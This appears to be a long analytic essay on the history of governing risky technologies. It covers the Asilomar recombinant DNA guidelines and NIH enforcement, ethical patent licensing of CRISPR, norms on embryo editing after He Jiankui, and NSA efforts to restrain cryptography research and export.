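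The physical containment levels ran from P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary laboratory whose staff worked carefully. P2 added restrictions on access and on procedures that might throw droplets into the air. A P3 laboratory drew air inwards to keep germs from drifting out, and its staff worked in ventilated safety cabinets. P4 was a sealed facility with airlocks, like those used for the deadliest viruses.

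The biological containment levels for *E. coli* ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, a standard laboratory strain that had already lost much of its ability to live in the gut. For EK2, tests had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million would maintain the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required similar evidence from tests in animals. Curtiss built an EK2 strain that could not make its cell wall without a chemical that is scarce in the human gut. According to Grace, such strains later proved hardier than scientists had believed, so they gave less protection than expected.

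The Guidelines graded animal DNA largely by how closely the animal was related to humans, on the theory that a mammal's DNA was more likely to contain a virus that could infect people. Copying the rat gene for insulin in *E. coli* required P3 with EK2, because rats are mammals but not primates. DNA from a monkey or a person required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, so a scientist could make up for a less secure laboratory by using a weaker microbe. DNA from a frog generally required only P2 with EK2.

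The insulin experiment also produced the best-known breach of the NIH rules. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing a Harvard team to clone the gene, used a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. The group destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. *Science* reported the lapse that September, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists. The danger was negligible, since NIH had certified the same plasmid that summer. But the breach showed that ambitious researchers could break a rule without colleagues noticing it, or at least without colleagues reporting it.

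### Why most laboratories obeyed

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, explains in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that most of the money for this research came from the federal government, chiefly from NIH and the National Science Foundation, and that researchers knew they could lose their grants if they broke the Guidelines. Other federal agencies that funded such work adopted the same rules, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

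NIH carried out the threat after a more serious breach. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in an unauthorised attempt to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. An NIH investigation found that he had violated both the Guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects. The agency penalised his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years. Cline treated the patients abroad but still depended on American funding, so NIH could punish him, though only after the experiment.

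The rules took a lot of time to administer. Fredrickson, who became NIH director in July 1975, estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978. The rules were also hard to change, because the first version had no clear procedure for revising it. Even Singer was worrying by early 1979 that the committee had begun to resemble a ponderous regulatory agency. A looser version was finally agreed in December 1978, and most of the restrictions disappeared over the next few years. Walters thinks that Asilomar and the committee together delayed research by two or three years at most.

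### The Cambridge dispute and the bills in Congress

Others did not have to accept the scientists' judgement. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the biologists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard opposed the research at Harvard, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and MIT agreed, at the city council's request, to suspend P3 work while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and allowed the research to resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. Ordinary residents had examined the evidence and broadly agreed with the scientists, which gave the Guidelines public support that a meeting of molecular biologists could not provide.

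Biologists then worked hard to stop Congress from regulating their research. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies, chaired by Fredrickson, recommended a national law that would cover private as well as public laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers introduced the administration's bill, and other legislators had their own. Many scientists feared that local and federal rules would accumulate and that a statute would be much harder to relax than guidelines. That summer 137 participants in the conference series that had raised the alarm in 1973 signed a letter warning Congress against excessive regulation. The American Society for Microbiology organised a similar campaign.

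New evidence helped the scientists argue against compulsory rules. In June 1977, a meeting of infectious-disease experts at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn the K-12 strain into an epidemic germ by accident. Cohen also circulated experiments suggesting that bacteria could join foreign DNA without human help. In the autumn Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill, and Congress passed none of the others. Berg believed that the prospect of a profitable industry did more to end interest in a ban. Whichever mattered most, the scientists had used the existence of voluntary rules as an argument against compulsory ones, and the same argument has appeared in later disputes over regulating technology companies.

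### The Cohen-Boyer licence

A company that took no federal money could ignore the Guidelines. A patent was one possible way to close this gap.

Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in late 1974, during the moratorium, and planned to share the proceeds with the University of California. The timing embarrassed Berg. He thought patenting would undercut his position as the main advocate of resuming the research under government rules, according to the introduction to *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents* (Reimers 1998).

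Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, set out three aims for the programme in a confidential draft, *Licensing Plan* (Reimers, 1976): to suit the ideals of a university, to encourage industry to develop the method, and to keep down controversy over biological hazards. Later accounts describe the third aim more ambitiously, as limiting the hazards themselves. Reimers thought that a patent might discourage companies from some hazardous research, since few firms would pay to develop a product without secure rights to sell it. But he wrote that Stanford could not "legislate morality" through a licence, and could not stop a licensee from doing dangerous work or having an accident. He proposed asking licensees to state that they understood the hazards and would take proper precautions. The plan also listed ten categories for possible field-of-use licences, including hormones, vitamins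 and antimicrobial drugs. These categories divided up the market without regard to which uses were safe.

NIH's policy went further, making the Guidelines' containment standards compulsory for Stanford's licensees. Because NIH had helped to pay for the research, its parent department had an agreement with Stanford governing the resulting patents. In June 1976 Stanford asked whether that agreement should apply to recombinant DNA, and Fredrickson consulted scientists, companies and other agencies. The resulting paper, NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977), recommended that universities keep their patents but attach a safety condition. In a letter to Stanford on 2 March 1978, Fredrickson confirmed that the department would amend each university's agreement so that the university could grant a licence only if the licensee promised to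 follow the containment standards "in any production or use of recombinant DNA molecules under the license".

It is much less certain whether this changed anyone's behaviour. Several people the National Institutes of Health (NIH) consulted doubted that patents were a good way to regulate safety, and one pointed out that universities had no means of monitoring their licensees. In its analysis, NIH called the condition an inadequate substitute for legislation. NIH also stated that anyone could use a patented invention for research without infringing the patent. If so, the licence could not have restricted the experiments that caused the alarm. American courts have since interpreted this research exemption very narrowly.

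The licence condition also arrived late, just as the rules it enforced were weakening. The first patent was not issued until December 1980. Companies had used the method without a licence or royalties until Stanford announced its terms in 1981, as Kramer (1981) reported in *Licensing Terms for Gene Patents*. By about 1982 NIH had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

Industry had mostly complied already. Johnson found in 1982 that most companies had chosen to follow the Guidelines, and Grace, writing much later, says that they apparently always did. Johnson's more cautious claim seems safer, because companies had no general duty to report what they were doing. Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent proposals to the NIH committee, which sometimes had to consider meeting in private to protect their secrets. Companies had reason to cooperate, since an accident might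 have led to lawsuits or to the federal law that they and the scientists hoped to avoid. Grace adds that companies had more money than universities to spend on safety.

The licence was a commercial success, eventually signing up 468 companies and earning Stanford about $255 million. Stanford let companies such as Genentech, Upjohn and DuPont comment on drafts, charged low fees to discourage lawsuits, and offered better terms to firms that signed by December 1981. These choices made sense because the university wanted everyone to use the method and hoped to license all of the roughly 200 firms then in the field, whereas a licensor that wants to prevent certain uses has to be willing to turn customers away.

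### What the scientists left out

The organisers of Asilomar excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Berg and Baltimore both thought the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. They were probably right about the meeting, since 150 biologists who could barely agree on how to contain bacteria would not have settled the ethics of changing people. But as a result, laboratory safety came to be treated as the whole problem. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that the participants assessed only experiments they wanted to do and took no account of commercial ventures or misuse.

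Biologists in Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, made a related objection at the time in an open letter to the conference. They said that molecular biologists were not capable of regulating the work wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a real part in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

The scientists best able to judge the hazard also had the most to gain from resuming the research, which gave good reason to doubt their impartiality. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the affair, admitted that he would probably have explained away the danger if his own work had been at stake.

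Walters defends the scientists by arguing that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risk, so it was prudent to think carefully before proceeding, even though the feared organisms never appeared. He also credits the NIH committee with meeting in public, publishing its records and broadening its membership from late 1978. This is a stronger defence of the committee than of Asilomar. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare nudged NIH into broadening the membership, and pressure from legislators and local critics had made narrow self-government harder to sustain.

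In February 2025, scientists, ethicists, security specialists and others returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, with a broader agenda that included biological weapons, artificial intelligence, and engineered organisms meant for release into the environment. By broadening the agenda, the organisers in effect conceded part of Krimsky's criticism, but they also made it harder to end with a short set of rules that everyone can follow. Gene editing had already brought biologists back to the question of altering human beings, which the 1975 meeting had excluded.

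The question of weapons mattered much sooner. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but its leaders then secretly expanded their biological weapons programme and set out to use the new genetics in it. One aim was to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to the first kind of experiment that Berg's committee had asked everyone to defer. The main civilian part of the programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

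Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference. Two came from the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow, whose director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, had helped persuade Soviet leaders that molecular biology could produce better weapons. The delegates may not have known about this. On the last day, their spokesman said that scientists could still be one community in a politically divided world.

Baltimore has said that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones, and that worrying about recombinant DNA may have distracted people from them. If he is right, leaving weapons off the Asilomar agenda mattered less than it first appears, although a plague strain that resists treatment is worse than one that doesn't. A fuller agenda in 1975 would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme. Its scientists worked in secret, so they risked no loss of reputation abroad, and their own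 government paid them, so NIH had no grants to withdraw. They were also breaking a treaty that their government had signed.

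## CRISPR: licence terms and a norm against editing embryos

In 1975 nobody could make a targeted change to a human embryo's genes, so the Asilomar organisers lost little by leaving the subject off their agenda. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that spread through biology laboratories from 2012, made such changes practical.

The usual version of CRISPR has two parts. Cas9 is a protein that cuts DNA, and the guide is a short strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that matches a DNA sequence of about twenty letters. Inside a cell, the guide leads Cas9 to the matching sequence, where Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA. If the cell makes errors when it repairs the cut, the gene usually stops working. If scientists also supply DNA with the sequence they want, the cell may copy that sequence in at the cut.

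Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes several ways the process can go wrong. Cas9 may cut in the wrong place, and a cell may delete DNA or lose a whole chromosome during the repair. An edited embryo can also become a mosaic, with different DNA in different cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't know what the rest contain. Base editing and prime editing, two newer methods from the Broad Institute, rewrite DNA without cutting through both strands, which makes such errors less likely.

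CRISPR is easy to copy because only the guide has to change for each new target, whereas older editing tools needed a new protein. The inventors published their methods, and Addgene, a non-profit repository, sends laboratories plasmids carrying the Cas9 gene for less than $100 each. As with Lewis's hybrid viruses, a laboratory needs the supplier only once. Developers could therefore do little to control CRISPR's use through secrecy or supply, so they turned to patents and professional norms.

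### The Broad Institute's forbidden uses

The Broad Institute, which has close ties to Harvard and MIT, owns many of the main CRISPR patents. It has signed more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014, according to its *Licensing gene editing systems*, but does not license the technology for human germline editing. The germline consists of eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them. A change to an early embryo normally reaches these cells, so later generations can inherit it.

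Companies that use CRISPR in agriculture have to accept three more limits. The institute's chief business officer, Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, gave the reasons for each:

- Licensees may not make gene drives, which spread a gene rapidly through a wild species. A drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it might also disrupt ecosystems.
- They may not create sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. Plants that are naturally sterile are exempt.
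- They may not modify tobacco, except for research not aimed at selling tobacco or to manufacture other products, such as medicinal proteins.

The ban on sterile seeds restricted little, since no company had ever sold them and a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium in 2000. The other two bans covered uses that someone was more likely to want.

The agricultural company Monsanto accepted these terms in September 2016. In *The rise of the ethical license*, Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017) presented the deal as a model. They argued that a patent owner can act without waiting for a consensus and often foresees controversial uses before anyone else. Courts can enforce a licence, unlike most professional guidelines, and the parties can fit its terms to the case. Guerrini and colleagues also warned that restrictions make a licence worth less, that an owner who adds them has to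 take responsibility for hard ethical judgements, and that another owner might sell the rights to a lucrative use that most people oppose.

Ethical licence terms can be hard to tell from commercial ones. In 2014 the Broad licensed its patents to Editas Medicine, which agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells, and not to alter animal cells to grow organs for transplant into people. Guerrini and colleagues counted both as socially beneficial restrictions. But the second may have been an ordinary division of the market, because the Harvard geneticist George Church co-founded a company in 2015 to develop pig organs for that purpose.

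### Where the licence stops

An enforceable licence term is useful only if the patent owner learns of a breach. The Broad's contracts with drug companies help it find out. One exclusive licence for base editing requires the company to report on its products every year, include the germline ban in every sublicence, and give the Broad copies of its sublicences to check. A sublicensee's breach counts as the company's own, although the company can keep its licence by fixing the breach. These checks suit a business that has investors and wants regulators to approve its products, but they would not reveal an experiment that the company left out of its report.

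The licence terms bind only those who take a licence. To stop anyone else, the Broad would have to find out about the work and sue for infringement in a country where it holds a valid patent. A court could then award damages or order the work to stop, but it could not reverse the birth of a child from an edited embryo or the release of a gene drive into the wild.

Patents are also national or regional, and the Broad does not hold the same rights everywhere. The European Patent Office revoked one of the Broad's main CRISPR patents over a defect in the paperwork and upheld the decision in 2020.

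Even where patents are valid, the Broad has rivals. *Patent protection for CRISPR* identifies three groups with foundational patents, among them Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, and her collaborator Emmanuelle Charpentier. A company that the Broad refused could try one of the others, but some competitors have adopted similar terms. A standard licence from Caribou, a company Doudna co-founded, also excludes editing human embryos and making gene drives. When the seed company Pioneer and the Broad combined their patents in a joint licence, they kept all three agricultural restrictions, as the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* explains. The Broad and its rivals adopted these restrictions voluntarily, and any of them could drop theirs.

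University research is a larger gap in the licence terms. The Broad lets non-profit institutions and government agencies use its tools for internal research without a written licence, even when a company pays for the work, as long as the institution can publish the results and owns any resulting patents. This helps science, but it exempts the laboratories most likely to work out how to edit embryos well.

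Patents expire twenty years after filing, so the earliest Broad patents will expire in about 2033. Guerrini and colleagues treated expiry as an advantage, because a temporary restriction gives society time to decide without making one institution's judgement permanent. But the expiry date depends on when the inventors filed, so the patents may expire before society has decided.

Guerrini and colleagues cited no case in which a patent owner had enforced an ethical term, and the Broad's public explanations of its policy mention none. This could mean that licensees obey the terms, that none of them wanted to do what the terms forbid, or that breaches went unnoticed.

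### Publishing the gene drive before building it

Kevin Esvelt, then a biologist at Harvard, tried to influence the use of gene drives by publicizing them. An animal normally passes a given gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and the cell copies the drive into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If each pair of animals leaves two surviving young, a carrier of an ordinary new gene will leave one carrier on average, but a carrier of a drive will leave two. The number of drive carriers will then double each generation until the drive is common.

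Esvelt realised in 2013 that CRISPR could do the cutting. In July 2014 he, Church and colleagues published the idea before showing that it worked. They described possible safeguards and asked for public discussion while there was still time to shape the research. Unlike Szilard, who had wanted secrecy, Esvelt wanted regulators and the public to hear about the danger before scientists had committed themselves.

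Secrecy would not have worked for long anyway. Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, at the University of California, San Diego, had independently developed a similar method, and in March 2015 they reported that it had spread a mutation among laboratory fruit flies. That summer Esvelt, Bier and other researchers jointly recommended several layers of containment for such experiments. The American National Academies published a report on gene drives in 2016, which Rozen cited when the Broad banned gene drives. Esvelt's early paper probably helped to start these discussions, but the San Diego result would have made them urgent even without it.

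Esvelt also wanted to use patents to make other researchers more open. Guerrini and colleagues describe his plan to enforce gene-drive patents against academics, whom the Broad exempts, if they did not disclose their research plans and the safety and ethical issues involved.

Esvelt has not recommended openness for every danger. A gene drive spreads over many generations, and researchers can detect it by sequencing DNA and may be able to counter it with another drive. But a virus able to start a pandemic could spread around the world before anyone had prepared a response, and he has argued that scientists should withhold some findings about such viruses.

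### A norm without a date or a judge

In January 2015 Doudna gathered a small group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists in Napa, California, including Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar. In *Science* that March, the group strongly discouraged anyone from using germline editing in patients until people had thoroughly examined the risks and benefits, but did not oppose laboratory research. Another group, led by the head of a company with a competing editing technology, asked scientists in *Nature* to stop editing human embryos even in the laboratory.

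In April, Junjiu Huang's team in Guangzhou published the first report of edited human embryos. Scientific American's *Human Embryo Editing Sparks Epic Ethical Debate* says the report surprised few scientists. The embryos could not have developed into babies, so the work did not conflict with the Napa statement. The group writing in *Nature* opposed such experiments, but its appeal appeared after Huang's team had finished them.

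In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was a broad consensus in society that the use was appropriate. Nobody had the job of deciding when these conditions had been met, so each scientist had to judge individually. Berg's committee had been more specific in 1974, when it named particular experiments and promised a meeting within months. In 2017 the American National Academies made the position even less clear by listing criteria under which a trial might be acceptable.

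### He Jiankui and the people who knew

He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team injected Cas9 and a guide RNA into their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The children did not need this, because clinics can already prevent infection by washing the father's sperm. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and the embryos showed signs of mosaicism, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits.

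The news broke in November 2018, just before a second international summit, held in Hong Kong. By then twins had been born, and a third child was born in 2019 from another pregnancy.

Several American scientists had heard about the project beforehand. Stephen Quake of Stanford, who had supervised He Jiankui's postdoctoral research, learned of the plan in 2016 and later received an email about the pregnancy. Quake said he had urged He Jiankui to get ethical approval. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, said he had strongly criticised the plan to He Jiankui in person early in 2018. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, heard of the pregnancy that April, objected by email and asked not to be kept informed. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, told the Associated Press that he had been present when some participants gave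 their consent, though his lawyers later said he had done no human research on the project. Stanford investigated its staff and cleared them of taking part.

None of the colleagues He Jiankui had told about his plan raised a public alarm. Some thought they had talked him out of it, some relied on his assurances about ethical review, and he had told them in confidence. There was also no obvious body to report him to. A professional norm depends on colleagues who are willing to expose a breach, but these colleagues objected only in private, and the project was still secret when the twins were born.

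China's health ministry banned the reproductive use of genetically altered embryos in 2003, but its guidelines carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the team had forged ethical review papers. Since 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a specific crime in China. The court's penalties were far more severe than any scientists could impose, but they came only after three children had been born from edited embryos.

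### The moratorium call of 2019

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a global moratorium on clinical germline editing in *Nature*. Among them were Berg, Charpentier and Feng Zhang, the Broad scientist behind many of the institute's CRISPR patents. Each government would promise not to allow any such editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally, and found broad agreement among its own people. Laboratory research could continue.

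The NIH director supported the proposal. The heads of the American and British scientific academies shared the concern but focused on an international commission to write detailed standards. Doudna did not sign. She preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium could last indefinitely and offered no path to responsible use. Baltimore was wary of rigid rules, so two of Asilomar's organisers took different sides.

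The proposal did include a path forward, which Doudna's objection seems to underrate. Its weakness was that governments had to choose to make the promise. No binding international agreement followed, although the World Health Organization urged regulators that July not to allow further clinical work. The organisers of the next summit, in London in 2023, said that nobody had yet established that heritable editing was safe and effective.

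### Did the norm fail?

Within four years the norm had failed to prevent the birth of an edited child, but it has done much better at keeping one such birth from leading to many. No other pregnancies from deliberately edited embryos are publicly known. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov openly proposed to implant edited embryos, at first to make children resistant to HIV and later to prevent an inherited form of deafness. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

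Some of this restraint came from a lack of demand. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help mainly those whose embryos would all inherit the disease. According to a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, there are fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. Far more people want taller or cleverer children, but hundreds or thousands of genetic variants influence those traits, so editing one or two would achieve little.

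American law also helped. For about a decade, Congress has used its annual spending bills to bar the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials of edited embryos. The law professor Hank Greely said in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that no federal statute forbids editing an embryo in a dish, and that the FDA gains authority when someone puts the embryo into a person. Some states do restrict the laboratory work. Congress must renew the federal ban with each spending bill, so a company could get rid of it without winning a new law in favour of embryo editing.

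### Start-ups and a new call for a pause

In May 2025 two professional societies for gene and cell therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on using heritable editing in patients. According to Undark, the groups expected the necessary safety research to take "much more than a decade", so the moratorium might have needed extending even if everyone observed it.

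Entrepreneurs, however, were already pursuing embryo editing. That August, NPR (2025) reported that Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, was the first company to announce that it meant to make gene-edited babies. Its co-founder, Cathy Tie, said she wanted to do so openly. A second company, Bootstrap Bio, hoped eventually to offer parents genes for intelligence. Stein (2025) reported that He Jiankui, who was out of prison, was also promising to resume his work.

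Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio soon closed, citing internal conflict and money problems, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing. Tie started again in March 2026 with Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and follow the applicable rules. But *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, from the same group, reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way past the federal restrictions. These laws generally let seriously ill patients use drugs that the FDA has not approved, and it is far from clear that they could cover an embryo. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company was still testing its methods on cells in September.

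Academic research has brought the technology closer to what these companies need. In a paper posted in 2026, a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported using base editing to change two places in the DNA of single-celled human embryos. The team did not intend to start a pregnancy and, according to Discover, called clinical use premature. The Washington Post's *DNA editing of human embryos reignites debate over designer babies* reports that the editing in this and another recent study was much more accurate than ordinary CRISPR, but that safety problems remain.

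*Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Alexis Komor, who helped to invent base editing, was alarmed and thought Egli's team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement". The Napa and Washington statements had allowed laboratory research, so any such agreement was stricter than the published norm. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for prospective parents, also supported the research. The Broad, which licenses base editing, forbids its commercial licensees to use it on the human germline but generally lets universities do this kind of research without a licence.

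A company that wanted to sell the results would be in a different position. A co-inventor of prime editing advises Preventive, a start-up that says it will study whether editing can safely prevent inherited disease. The Broad also licenses prime editing, so the inventor's support would not by itself give Preventive the right to use it on embryos. The company could look for another editing tool, wait for the patents to expire, or go abroad. According to Undark, it has considered experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

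## Cryptography: secrecy, export rules and design

Cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers, is even harder to restrict than CRISPR. Sending secret messages takes only a computer and a published method, while editing embryos also takes a laboratory and skilled staff. Cryptography's developers also disagreed about who should have it. Government agencies invented much of it and tried to keep the strongest methods from foreign states and criminals. University researchers and independent programmers reinvented some of the same methods and wanted everyone to have them.

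### How public-key encryption works

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient had to share a key, so somebody had to deliver it safely beforehand. This was difficult for armed forces, which needed vast numbers of keys.

Public-key encryption removes the need to deliver a secret key. The recipient makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key can unscramble it.

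The best-known version, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while working out which primes produced a given product is very hard. Suppose the recipient chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with a second number, 3. To send the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of a private number, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves 4 again. The private number has to satisfy

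3 × 7 = 1 + a multiple of (3 − 1)(11 − 1)

so anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can also find the 7. That is trivial here, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

### GCHQ's secret discovery

The first people to find this method worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about protecting phone calls. The recipient would add noise to the line so that eavesdroppers couldn't hear the speaker, then subtract it, since only the recipient knew what the noise was. The scheme was impractical, but it showed that the sender needs no secret if the recipient takes part in the encryption.

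Ellis proved in January 1970 that ordinary messages could work the same way, at least in theory. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method that was essentially RSA. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line and wrote it up in August 1976.

That November, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published an almost identical method of agreeing on a key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT developed RSA in 1977. GCHQ's staff had kept their work secret far better than the physicists of 1939, but this delayed public discovery of the general idea by only about six years and of RSA by less than four. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*.

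It is unclear whether GCHQ gained much from those years. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier argues that the British did not see the method as a solution to key management and did not think of digital signatures, which use a private key to show who wrote a message. The first claim conflicts with Ellis's own account, which begins with the burden of managing keys. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) also said that the cost of distributing keys had prompted the search. But he added that computing was at first too expensive for the method to be of much use, and admitted that the agency was "not instinctively keen to share" with outside academics. By the time the internet made public-key encryption essential, anyone could read about it.

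### The NSA and the universities

The Stanford work alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that it might be breaking arms export laws. The institute had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on related work. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

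The letter still frightened people. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if a court found him guilty, the university could not go to jail for him. The lawyer advised against letting two graduate students present their own papers, so Hellman presented them while the students stood beside him on stage. Nobody was prosecuted. The MIT group had meanwhile offered its report on RSA to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests.

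The government had more power over inventors who wanted patents than over researchers who simply published, because patent applicants had to show it their inventions first. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It issued a similar order to three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the Patent Office lifted them in 1978.

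The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed in 1977 to let the NSA review proposals on cryptography, but kept the final decision. An earlier review had failed to stop RSA. The NSA approved the grant that supported Rivest's work because, according to an internal history, his proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat. In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Rivest and Adleman and suggested that they discuss funding with it directly. The NSF funded both anyway. Adleman's award required him to wait up to sixty days before publishing any result that might need classification, so that officials could review it. Biologists had followed the recombinant DNA rules partly because the agency that wrote them also paid for their research. The NSA could not use funding this way because the NSF controlled the money and wanted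 the research to go ahead.

Inman also sought a law restricting cryptographic research but found little support in Congress or the White House, so voluntary review was the remaining option. In 1980 a group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, began work on a plan. The group recommended that authors be able to send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly, with reasons for any changes it wanted, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

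By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with their authors. Wallerstein thought the arrangement would be hard to copy elsewhere, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. It also helped that the NSA rarely objected, since most authors lost nothing by complying. But the scheme started after the important discoveries were public, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through. Reviews continued for about a decade until, as Inman recalled, the growing uses of cryptography overwhelmed them.

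Publication did less damage than the NSA had feared. Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he expected, and that few others wanted them. If he was right, lack of interest protected the agency's eavesdropping for longer than its efforts to restrain researchers did.

### Key length and the 40-bit limit

The NSA had more success influencing products. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which banks and many other businesses used. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the cipher's key from 64 bits (ones and zeros) to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Companies that wanted their products to work with everyone else's had good reason to follow the standard, so the compromise affected thousands of buyers who had never dealt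 with the NSA.

Export rules extended this approach to commercial software. American law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. In 1992 the government agreed to speed up approval of mass-market programs that used either of two ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. Americans could legally use longer keys at home, but in practice foreign customers got 40-bit keys.

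There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. The table shows how long it takes to try every possible key of each length at two speeds. On average, an attacker finds the right key after trying half of them.

| Key length | Possible keys | At 1 million keys a second | At 100 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days | 11 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 years | 8 days |
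| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ years | 1.1 × 10²⁰ years |

Both speeds were realistic in the 1990s. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to break the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's web browser in eight days, testing a little under a million keys a second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. An intelligence agency could presumably have searched faster. Neither system would have made noticeable progress against a 128-bit key.

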